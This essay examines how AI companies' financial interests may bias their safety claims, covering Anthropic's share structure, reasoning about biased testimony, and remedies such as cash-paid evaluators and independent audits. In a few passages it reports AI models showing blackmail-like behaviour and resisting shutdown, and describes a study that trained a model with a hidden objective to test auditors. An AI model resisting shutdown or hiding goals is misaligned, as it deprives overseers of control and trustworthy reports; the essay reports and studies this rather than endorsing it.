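Of the four claims, this one fits a builder's financial interest most closely. The best model brings in the most revenue and, on this theory, the most influence, so the company can justify almost any commercial success as a gain for safety. Anthropic presented its share sale to investors as a step towards reducing AI's risks. The theory would be more persuasive if it sometimes required the company to earn less. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The dispute with the military is the clearest example that outsiders can check.

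### "We will stop if necessary"

Amodei writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on people changing their minds when doing so would lose them billions of dollars. A rule written in advance would be more reliable, because it could bind leaders who had since talked themselves out of their worries. Anthropic had unilateral commitments to pause but dropped them in February 2026, as the organisers of the November statement point out (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

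Anthropic has shown that it will slow down a little. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and Amodei says no incident forced the delay. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time each measure would gain.

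| Measure | Status | Median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one model's training by six weeks | Anthropic is doing this | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic is trying this | 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for the automation of nearly all office work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei wants a law | About 2 months for automated research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |

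The training delay adds so little time because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week would be far too short to solve alignment. The waiting periods add more time, though the estimates assume that companies apply a waiting period to every new model as AI speeds up its own development.

Six weeks is a much bigger sacrifice commercially, if Amodei is right that competitors are only months apart. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial loss for safety than that it has made the world much safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more in the long run.

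OpenAI made a similar sacrifice by holding back a model it had already paid to develop. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests. But OpenAI kept working on other models and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

None of these examples shows what either company would do if it had to stop for years. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Mills reports that it must make some of those payments regardless of demand for its products, and that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can automate AI research. He also takes it to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will pace itself only if the whole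 industry does.

The founders' control of Anthropic makes it hard for outside shareholders to force them to race, but also hard for anyone to force them to stop. A trust with no financial stake appoints four of the seven directors, but NPR reports that the founders could dissolve it if all seven of them agreed and a majority of voting shareholders backed them.

A promise to stop later requires nothing of a builder today, and it makes the other three claims more comfortable to hold. Someone who expects to recognise the danger in time can join the race without thinking of herself as reckless. Stockton Rush also named a warning sign in advance, but he kept diving after it appeared.

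### Founders who were worried before there was money

Amodei was worried about AI, and had reasons for building it, before Anthropic existed. He writes that the risks raised the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all, and that he answered it partly by reasoning that the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI. But he had joined the field in 2014, and this answer allowed him to continue a career he had already begun. His money did not cause the original belief, though it may have made the belief harder to give up.

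Amodei has also become more cautious as he has become richer. He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and says the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. If his growing fortune were the main influence on his opinions, one would expect him to have become less cautious.

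The coordinated slowdown he wants would cost Anthropic less than most slowdowns would. He writes that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He might prefer it because it serves his interests, or just because it's the only kind his competitors would accept.

### Builders and investors who deny the risk

Other builders and investors think the catastrophe is imaginary. Yann LeCun thinks so mainly because he believes intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate others because they evolved as social animals, and that machines won't want to unless someone gives them that drive. Stuart Russell replied that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task if it is off. Some evidence has since supported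 Russell's view. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.

LeCun also thinks language models won't reach human-level intelligence. This opinion suits him now, because his company is developing an alternative. But he also held it when it was less convenient, while he worked at Meta and the company was spending billions on language models.

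In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no wants of its own. He dismissed professional risk researchers as "paid to be doomers". By that standard, he deserves at least as much suspicion, since his firm could lose far more from strict regulation than a researcher could lose in salary. He also doesn't address the harm a machine could do by pursuing a badly chosen goal without wanting anything.

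In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His claim was about timing, and it was fairly reasonable when human-level AI looked decades away. It is much harder to defend now that companies are trying to automate their own research.

A founder with a reputation for caution can benefit from either denying that AI is dangerous or believing "better us than them." An investor with shares in twenty AI companies doesn't much care which of them wins, and does better if nobody thinks there is a danger to regulate. One would therefore expect outright denial to be more common among investors than among the founders of frontier companies. Andreessen and Amodei fit that pattern and LeCun doesn't, but nobody seems to have measured how common denial is in each group.

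Social pressure also encourages denial. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record, told Qureshi that people who want to speed AI up have turned "doomer" into an insult. She thinks this discourages young engineers from working on safety. Some of the researchers she interviewed expect mass unemployment and keep building partly to secure their own future before it comes, a reason that doesn't require a flattering view of their company.

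Sun also met a few influential people who don't mind if AI takes over. One told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Someone with that view can sound optimistic without underestimating the chance of a takeover, because he doesn't regard it as a catastrophe.

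## How much to discount what an interested person says

Professional risk researchers' pay is no evidence that AI is safe, even if Marc Andreessen is right that they are "paid to be doomers". Treating it as evidence would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true only by how someone came to hold it. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would lose the election otherwise. Her position could still be right. Nor would a position be correct just because it lost her donations. Similarly, an AI company's models are no more dangerous because an executive owns $30 billion of its shares.

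A belief's origin matters when a listener has to take someone's word for it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of people who can't evaluate a chess computer's move but trust it because they know how the program searches for moves. According to The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, facts about a speaker can be relevant to testimony but not to the reasoning in an argument.

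One statement can contain both reasoning that outsiders can judge and facts they have to take on trust. Suppose an engineer says her company's new model is safe because it refused all 5,000 dangerous requests in a test. An outsider can judge whether 5,000 refusals would show that the model is safe, but has to trust her about the result.

Even when a belief's origin matters, a bad origin is seldom a reason to believe the opposite. Klement notes that a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Only a source that is usually wrong gives people a reason to believe the opposite of its claims, and he thinks such sources are rare. If wishful thinking produced an AI builder's optimism, listeners should give that optimism less weight, but its origin doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

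### When a listener can suspect bias

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what a listener needs to know before discounting someone as biased. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you then learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, because few parents judge their own children's playing impartially. But you can't reason that he must be biased because you are right and he disagrees, since that would let you dismiss anyone who disagrees with you.

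Ballantyne then adds that the father is a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. His training might cancel out the bias. So a listener needs evidence that an interest tends to distort this kind of judgment and that the speaker has that interest. The listener must also look for anything that might offset its effect. Ballantyne doubts that people usually do.

He also thinks people are poor judges of bias. They judge others by their behaviour and themselves by introspection, but a biased judgment feels the same as an unbiased one. He compares this to lack of oxygen, which people can also fail to notice in themselves. In an experiment reported in 1919, two scientists sat in a chamber while a pump removed the air. Onlookers saw them turn blue and let air back in, and one of the scientists wrote an indignant note about it.

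Ballantyne concludes that people can't dismiss their opponents for bias as often as they would like, and should be less confident in their own controversial views. A campaigner who thinks greed explains an investor's calm should therefore ask what might be distorting their own view.

Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, is much more willing to count motives as evidence. He imagines a billionaire who sincerely concludes, from fairly sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. The billionaire could have reached this belief through unbiased reasoning, but it would be quite a coincidence if that reasoning produced the same belief that self-interest would have. The convenience of the belief is therefore some evidence that his interests shaped it.

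Some philosophers reply that the billionaire only needs to recheck his arguments. Worsnip answers that whatever biased the billionaire the first time can bias him again. Worsnip thinks people should become less confident in a belief just because it is convenient. By that standard, an AI builder who thinks her company makes the world safer should be a little less sure of it, even if she can't find anything wrong with her reasons.

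Worsnip seems right that a belief's convenience for the person who holds it is evidence of bias, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many people without the interest agree. Twelve of the seventeen authors who asked for strong evidence before governments regulate AI apparently had no company ties, which makes the same view less suspicious in the five who did. Ballantyne's caution also applies fairly strongly to AI. He counts climate scientists funded by the oil industry as an easy case, but there strong evidence shows that those who deny human-caused warming are wrong, and nobody has such evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

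The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that an unbiased person can generally resist doubts about their impartiality better than a biased person can. A review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the case of a man who has a reliable inner compass but no reason to trust it. He is always right about which way is north, but as far as he can tell he is guessing. The objection matters here because a listener can't tell which speakers are unbiased either.

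### Working out the discount

A listener who suspects bias still has to decide how much difference it makes. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, argue that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source, and that probability theory can take account of it. The rule is

odds after the testimony = odds before × (chance of the testimony if the claim is true ÷ chance of the testimony if the claim is false)

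Suppose a listener thinks an AI system has a 50% chance of being safe, or odds of 1 to 1. A disinterested expert says "safe" 90% of the time when a system is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. Hearing "safe" from this expert multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5, and raises the probability of safety to 82%. An interested expert says "safe" 98% of the time when a system is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't. Hearing "safe" from this expert multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 and raises the probability to 62%.

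A warning, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the interested expert. She warns 40% of the time when there is danger and 2% of the time when there is none, so her warning multiplies the odds of danger by 20. The disinterested expert warns 80% and 10% of the time in the same cases, so his warning multiplies the odds by 8.

| Expert | Probability of safety after "safe" | Probability of danger after a warning |
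|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 82% | 89% |
| Gains from reassurance | 62% | 95% |
| Gains from reassurance and from warnings | 57% | 67% |

The last row describes an expert who still warns 40% of the time when there is danger, but also 20% of the time when there is none, perhaps because warnings attract recruits or make a product look powerful. Her warning only doubles the odds of danger. Her reassurance is also weaker evidence of safety, because she now gives it for fewer of the safe systems.

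An interested person's warning therefore deserves extra weight only if she would hardly ever give it falsely. In this example, her warning is more convincing than the disinterested expert's as long as she gives false warnings less than 5% of the time. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence probably meets that standard, since it is hard to see why he would say it if it weren't true. The warnings in the company's prospectus probably don't, because including them is legally prudent whether or not they are true.

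The interested expert's warning is very convincing, but someone who waits for it will also miss most of the dangers, because when there is danger, she says "safe" 60% of the time.

The rule applies equally to people paid to worry, whose warnings deserve a discount and whose reassurance deserves extra weight.

The discount is the same whether the interested expert is lying or has deceived herself, because it depends only on how often her statements turn out to be true.

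The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI experts give false reassurance. The experiments on pay and belief mostly found modest biases, so the 60% rate assumed for the interested expert may be too high. If she gave false reassurance 30% of the time, hearing "safe" from her would raise the probability to 77%, not far below the disinterested expert's 82%.

Two careful listeners who apply the same discount to the same expert can also disagree because they started with different beliefs. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a system is safe should raise that estimate to 33% after the disinterested expert's reassurance and to 15% after the interested one's.

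### Arguments that a listener can check

An argument needs no discount if the listener can check all of it. If an AI company publishes a proof that a program can't leak a password, and a proof checker accepts it, it doesn't matter who owns shares in the company. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) similarly argues that the origins of one's own beliefs are logically irrelevant to their truth if one has independent grounds for them. Anyone can assess Yann LeCun's argument that machines won't want power unless someone gives them the drive, so his $3 billion company is no reason to discount it.

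Most arguments about AI risk are harder to check than a proof. Worsnip notes that biased reasoning often gives some considerations a bit too much weight and others too little, which is very hard to demonstrate. A listener who can't find a mistake in such an argument is still partly relying on the judgment of the person who made it.

An interested person can also choose which arguments to present. Suppose there are five good reasons to think a model is safe and five to think it isn't, and the company's spokesman gives only the first five. Each may survive checking, but a listener who treats them as a fair sample of the evidence will be much too confident. A well-run drug trial can mislead in the same way if it compares the drug with a weak rival treatment. To correct for this, a listener can look for the missing five reasons, which are usually easiest to get from someone who wants the opposite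 conclusion.

### Colleagues who agree

Ten biased experts should be far more convincing than one if they make their mistakes independently. If each were as biased as the interested expert, hearing "safe" from all ten would multiply the odds of safety by 1.6 ten times over, raising the probability from 50% to 99%.

Colleagues at an AI company aren't independent in this way. They read the same test reports, own shares in the same company and talk to each other. If denial spreads among colleagues, as in Bénabou's model, their mistakes will tend to occur together.

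Suppose half of all companies are in denial, and everyone at them says "safe" whatever the facts. At the other half, each person says "safe" 96% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A listener who doesn't know which kind of company a speaker comes from will hear "safe" 98% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the same rates as from the interested expert.

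| Colleagues who all say "safe" | Probability of safety if their mistakes are independent | Probability of safety if they may share in denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 81% | 65% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Reassurance from a second and third colleague adds slightly to the evidence that a system is safe, but unanimous reassurance from a hundred colleagues is weaker evidence than reassurance from one. A hundred people thinking for themselves would almost never agree completely, even about a safe system, so their unanimity suggests denial. In this example, nine reassurances and one warning are much better evidence of safety than ten reassurances, because the warning shows that the company isn't in denial. Real colleagues can also share an honest mistake, so a single dissenter is less reassuring in practice than in the example.

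Worsnip similarly argues, against the philosopher Roger White, that disagreement is more worrying when opinions follow people's backgrounds or interests than when they are scattered at random. Worsnip's reason is that the pattern makes it more likely that interests shaped the opinions, probably on both sides. For the same reason, a survey that compares AI researchers by employer may contain far fewer independent opinions than it has respondents.

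Witnesses can be a biased sample even if none of them is biased. Ballantyne mentions a juror who discounts the evidence of a lawyer's experts because he knows that the lawyer will look for experts who support her side. Similarly, a company deciding which of its scientists will speak to Congress may be choosing among honest people who disagree.

A listener can get more independent testimony by asking people whose interests differ on the question. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite interests in whether Anthropic is the more careful company, so their agreement on that would be informative. Their agreement on whether governments need to stop AI development is less informative, because they have much the same interest in the answer. The two Anthropic researchers who backed Jacob Coxon's account had more reason than he did to defend the company, so their support is stronger evidence than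 the support of two campaigners who already agreed with him.

### Expertise against bias

A neutral person who knows little can be a worse guide than a biased expert. Suppose an outsider with no stake in AI says "safe" 60% of the time when a system is safe and 45% of the time when it isn't. His reassurance raises the probability of safety from 50% to 57%, while reassurance from the expert who owns shares raises it to 62%. His warning raises the probability of danger from 50% to 58%, while hers raises it to 95%.

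The submersible professionals who warned Stockton Rush knew how to test a hull, and an accident would have frightened away their customers as well as his. A cynic could have accused them of trying to hurt a competitor, but a listener who dismissed both them and Rush as interested parties would have ignored the best information available.

Expertise can also reduce the bias itself, as it might for Aksel's father, but perhaps only on some questions. Like the experienced debaters, AI researchers may be fairly reliable about facts, such as what a model did in a test, but still too hopeful about how their company's plans will turn out.

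How much expertise offsets bias depends on the question. An engineer at a frontier company may know more than almost anyone outside it about whether its latest model tries to deceive its testers. She probably knows no more than other well-read people about whether the United States and China could agree to slow AI development, though she has just as much to gain from believing they couldn't. A retired arms-control negotiator with no AI shares would be a better person to ask about that.

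## Ways to remove or offset the conflict

A retired arms-control negotiator can replace an engineer with a stake in the answer on some questions, but often only insiders know enough to judge. In those cases, the remaining options are to change what the insiders stand to gain or to give someone else the power to check or overrule them. Medicine, banking and government have tried most ways of doing this, and AI companies have begun to copy a few.

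### Declaring the interest

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it leaves the speaker's interest in place and helps only if listeners correct for that interest by about the right amount.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure of conflicts of interest with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants looked briefly at each jar from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for accurate guesses. They also got advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

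| Adviser earned more for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| A high guess | No | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess | Yes | About $24 | About $18 |

People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3 for people who didn't. But their advisers had raised the advice by another $4, so the informed group guessed higher and earned less than the uninformed group. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel freer to act on an interest once they have admitted it.

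Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had none. An academic offered both a company grant and a public one might choose the public one for the same reason, but an AI company's engineer who is paid mostly in shares can't avoid the conflict.

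The article on evidence-based AI policy left out five company affiliations. Declaring them would have helped readers, who would have known to check the argument more carefully. A declaration helps much less when readers can't check the claim. Dario Amodei is widely known to own billions of dollars of Anthropic shares, but readers still have to guess how much to discount his opinion that the company makes the world safer.

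### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The LessWrong post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes that the people who judge whether a model is safe should earn as much as their colleagues but own no shares. A warning that delayed a release would then no longer reduce their savings.

Large companies can afford to replace evaluators' equity with cash. One commenter on the post estimated that mid-level engineers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of 1,000 engineers would cost nearly $600 million a year, but replacing it for 50 evaluators would cost about $28 million. Pay has risen a lot since that estimate, but even ten times as much, $280 million a year, would be a small expense for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz.

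Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The engineer who runs a test may have less influence than the manager who chooses the tests, and the chief executive has more than either. If only the engineer gives up her shares, the person who can overrule her still has billions of dollars at stake. A strict definition would also make it awkward for people to move between evaluation and other work.

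Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research favours cash, but gave the strongest objection to it he knew of. An evaluator who holds shares can later send a costly signal, because a warning is more believable if it will lose her a fortune. The signal would be weaker if everyone knew she didn't care about money. Another commenter replied that a company shouldn't need such signals, and should instead decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, then act on the estimate whoever makes it. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect companies to work that well.

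His objection has some merit, but the shares also make her less likely to give the warning at all. Holding shares may make a warning more credible inside a company than outside it. Colleagues would find it hard to dismiss an engineer who tells them "this will hurt my shares as much as yours", whereas much of the public already suspects that talk of extinction is advertising.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to take equity when he joined Anthropic to work on the character of its models. He accepted that equity could bias him and that refusing it would remove much of that bias. He took it anyway, at least for the time being. The money mattered to him, partly because he could give much of it away and partly for personal reasons such as security, family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He said he would try to live so that he could afford to leave the company or see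 its shares collapse, and that he might give up the equity later.

A critic replied that someone who evaluates a model's character should at least not stand to lose a huge sum by concluding that the model is unsafe. Carlsmith's plan to reconsider is also weak because it requires him to notice that the shares are affecting his judgment. People are poor at noticing this, and the agents in the E-Settle experiment underestimated their own bias.

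One of Carlsmith's colleagues defended holding equity by saying that they hardly ever thought about it when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. They thought that friends, a prestigious job and even living in Berkeley or San Francisco biased them far more. The first claim is weak evidence, because a bias needn't be conscious. The second is consistent with the E-Settle experiment, in which agents on a flat fee favoured their client's side about as much as agents with a stake in the price. Paying an evaluator in cash instead of equity would therefore probably remove only part of her bias, since she would still work for the company and eat lunch with the people whose model she was testing.

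Commenters on the original proposal also suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. It would reward an evaluator for the outcome the public wants rather than for a high share price. But someone would have to decide when that outcome had happened, and an optimist would expect the payout anyway. Another commenter proposed paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a large prize. Only people with other income could afford to take such a job, and whoever supplied that income might influence them.

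### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Banks have tried to make pay depend on how decisions turn out. Since the financial crisis, regulators in Britain and elsewhere have made banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years. A clawback goes further by making people return money they have already received.

American listed companies must now recover some executive pay if they have to correct their accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. The rule applies to pay that depends on financial results, not to shares that vest just because someone stayed in the job, and it isn't triggered by safety failures. An AI company could write a broader rule, under which the people who approve a model lose their bonuses if it later does something their tests should have caught.

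Deferring pay works best on people who already know about a danger and plan to leave before it arrives. Suppose an evaluator will lose a $500,000 bonus if a model she approves has a serious flaw. If she thinks the chance of a flaw is 10%, she expects approval to cost her $50,000 on average. If she has talked herself into believing the chance is 2%, she expects it to cost only $10,000. The penalty therefore deters people less the more they underestimate the danger.

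The evidence from banking fits this. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) studied the heads of American banks before and during the financial crisis. Like the mortgage managers with their houses, these executives had a strong financial reason to spot the danger, because most had large holdings in their own banks. Most didn't sell before the crash, and they lost a lot of money. Banks whose chief executives had interests closer to their shareholders' did no better than others, and may have done worse.

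Clawbacks might encourage evaluators to check more carefully for failures that would come to light within a few years, such as a model helping a criminal break into a bank, but they can't penalize anyone after human extinction. They could also lead evaluators to hide evidence of flaws they had missed, so a company would have to let evaluators report their own mistakes without losing their bonuses.

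### Giving the money away

The 80% pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders greatly reduce what they can spend on themselves. But each founder would still keep about $6 billion at early December's price, more than anyone needs to be comfortable, so it isn't clear that the other $24 billion biased them much before they pledged it.

Pledged shares can bias their owner too, because they are worth more to the charities if the company does well. If Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, a founder's chosen causes would lose about $2.4 billion. Someone who plans to spend the money on fighting malaria or on AI safety has an unselfish reason to want the company to succeed, and may find it easier to excuse a biased judgment made for a good cause. In experiments by Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely (2013), people cheated more when someone else also benefited.

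Anthropic's matching scheme strengthens this motive. It reportedly adds three dollars to every dollar that early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. Suppose one of them has 100,000 shares and gives away half. If the match also comes in shares, charities get 200,000 and she keeps 50,000. Before the gift, a 10% fall in the share price, from $126 to $113.40, would have cost her $1.26 million. After it, the same fall would cost her half as much, $630,000, but would also cost causes she cares about $2.5 million.

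The Anthropic employee who thought equity hardly affected them has legally committed half of their shares to charity. The employee says that colleagues hold far more and will give to similar causes, so they would want the company to prosper for the sake of those donations even if they owned no shares themselves. If so, an individual who pledges shares or refuses equity doesn't reduce this kind of bias much.

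Founders can also give away shares without giving up control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' voting majority comes from a single special share, and each founder can keep a say in how it is voted after giving away 98% of their ordinary shares. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity, but Lichtenberg reports that he still votes those shares. This could benefit safety, because a founder who has given away nearly all their shares could still resist investors who want a faster release.

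A pledge would remove more of the conflict if the charity sold the shares as soon as it received them and invested the money in something unrelated to AI. Lock-ups prevent an immediate sale, and a donor who expects the price to rise will be tempted to wait. By contrast, Anthropic gave its new Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million shares, worth about $107 billion in early December. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fund may support people who lose their jobs to AI. If it does so without selling its shares, those people will also have an interest in Anthropic's share price.

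### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The best experiment on any of these remedies took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution might lose the customer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years.

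In the reformed group, the experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that was higher than what factories usually paid. Engineers from technical colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made the largest cuts.

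Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest people. The reform may have stopped lies rather than self-deception, because an auditor who writes down a number just under the limit probably knows he is misreporting. The reformed factories got the random assignment, the central payment and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

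AI evaluation in 2026 includes some parts of the reform and lacks others.

| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Evaluation of frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Chance | Usually the AI company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Donors or governments for some evaluators, AI companies for others |
| Who checks the evaluator | Engineers who repeat a sample of the measurements | Nobody routinely |
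| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | Mainly reputation |
| Can the company refuse? | No, the law required the audit | Mostly yes |

METR refuses money from AI companies, and Anthropic has a policy of seeking outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Both measures address the conflict created by payment, but METR and the other non-profits still depend on the companies for access. Taxpayers fund government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but these testers have also relied largely on companies' cooperation. The European Commission comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement, since it can now evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not the company agrees.

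Repeat measurements would be harder to use for AI, because nobody can measure the true chance of losing control of a model. Evaluators could instead look for a problem that someone has hidden on purpose. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, unlike the others, could use the model but not inspect its internals or training data. A regulator could mix models like this one in with real ones and reward the evaluators who caught them. This would test only whether evaluators can find flaws of a known kind, which isn't enough for superintelligence, but nobody checks even that now.

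### Directors without shares

OpenAI tried giving control to people with no financial stake in its success. It began as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board controlled the business that investors later funded. The board's independent directors owned no shares in that business and had a duty to humanity instead of to investors.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. The company was then arranging a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that around 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman had his job back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

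The directors had no financial conflict, but everyone they depended on did. They could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. A board like this can remove the conflict from a decision and still be unable to enforce that decision.

It would be wrong to conclude that the staff signed for the money. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size that year, so many of them probably had few shares they could sell, though their unvested grants would also have lost value. They also liked Altman, and the board never gave them a good explanation for firing him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it, seemingly more out of alarm at the company's collapse than concern for his equity.

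It isn't certain that safety concerns led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter say they were apparently part of the reason. A law firm hired by OpenAI's board reported in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for that report, so its findings also warrant some caution.

Critics usually fear that directors like these will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much, because nobody can remove them and nothing rewards them for doing the job well. Jesse Fried thinks this happened at OpenAI, and that an attempt to make it safer probably made it less safe. He points out in Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and leading researchers who shared their concerns later left too.

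His other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would stop its Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell it. Both boards failed in the same way, because the people around them could undo what they decided. Still, two failures are very little evidence, and an ice-cream boycott has little in common with a decision about superintelligence.

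OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the business, and a committee of the foundation can block decisions on safety. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so the people with the power to block decisions would mostly be reviewing their own.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some of Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's arrangement, and they designed a different one. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, can sue them and often pay them in shares, which encourages directors to put shareholders first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and elect a growing number of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The company wanted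 them to make sure, for instance, that its leaders had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. It didn't expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

The trust now has the right to appoint four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a model's release, they would therefore have to persuade the directors or replace them. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, but doesn't say the same about the directors they choose.

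The trust can lose its majority on the board if one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October 2026, when the rules let the chief executive break a tie. The three directors chosen by the trust could therefore have lost a vote to the other three, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq also doesn't require the committee that nominates Anthropic's directors to be independent, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it.

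The trust's greatest weakness is that other people can abolish it. As of 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was set to grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this a failsafe that protects stockholders.

The rules since the listing protect the trust from outside investors, who can't abolish it unless all seven founders agree, but they protect it much less from the founders themselves. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described the same danger to NPR. If the trustees wanted to hold back a powerful model for more tests, the founders and employees could join forces against them. The founders and employees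 have the most money at stake, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly a workforce can unite behind its chief executive. But a single founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust.

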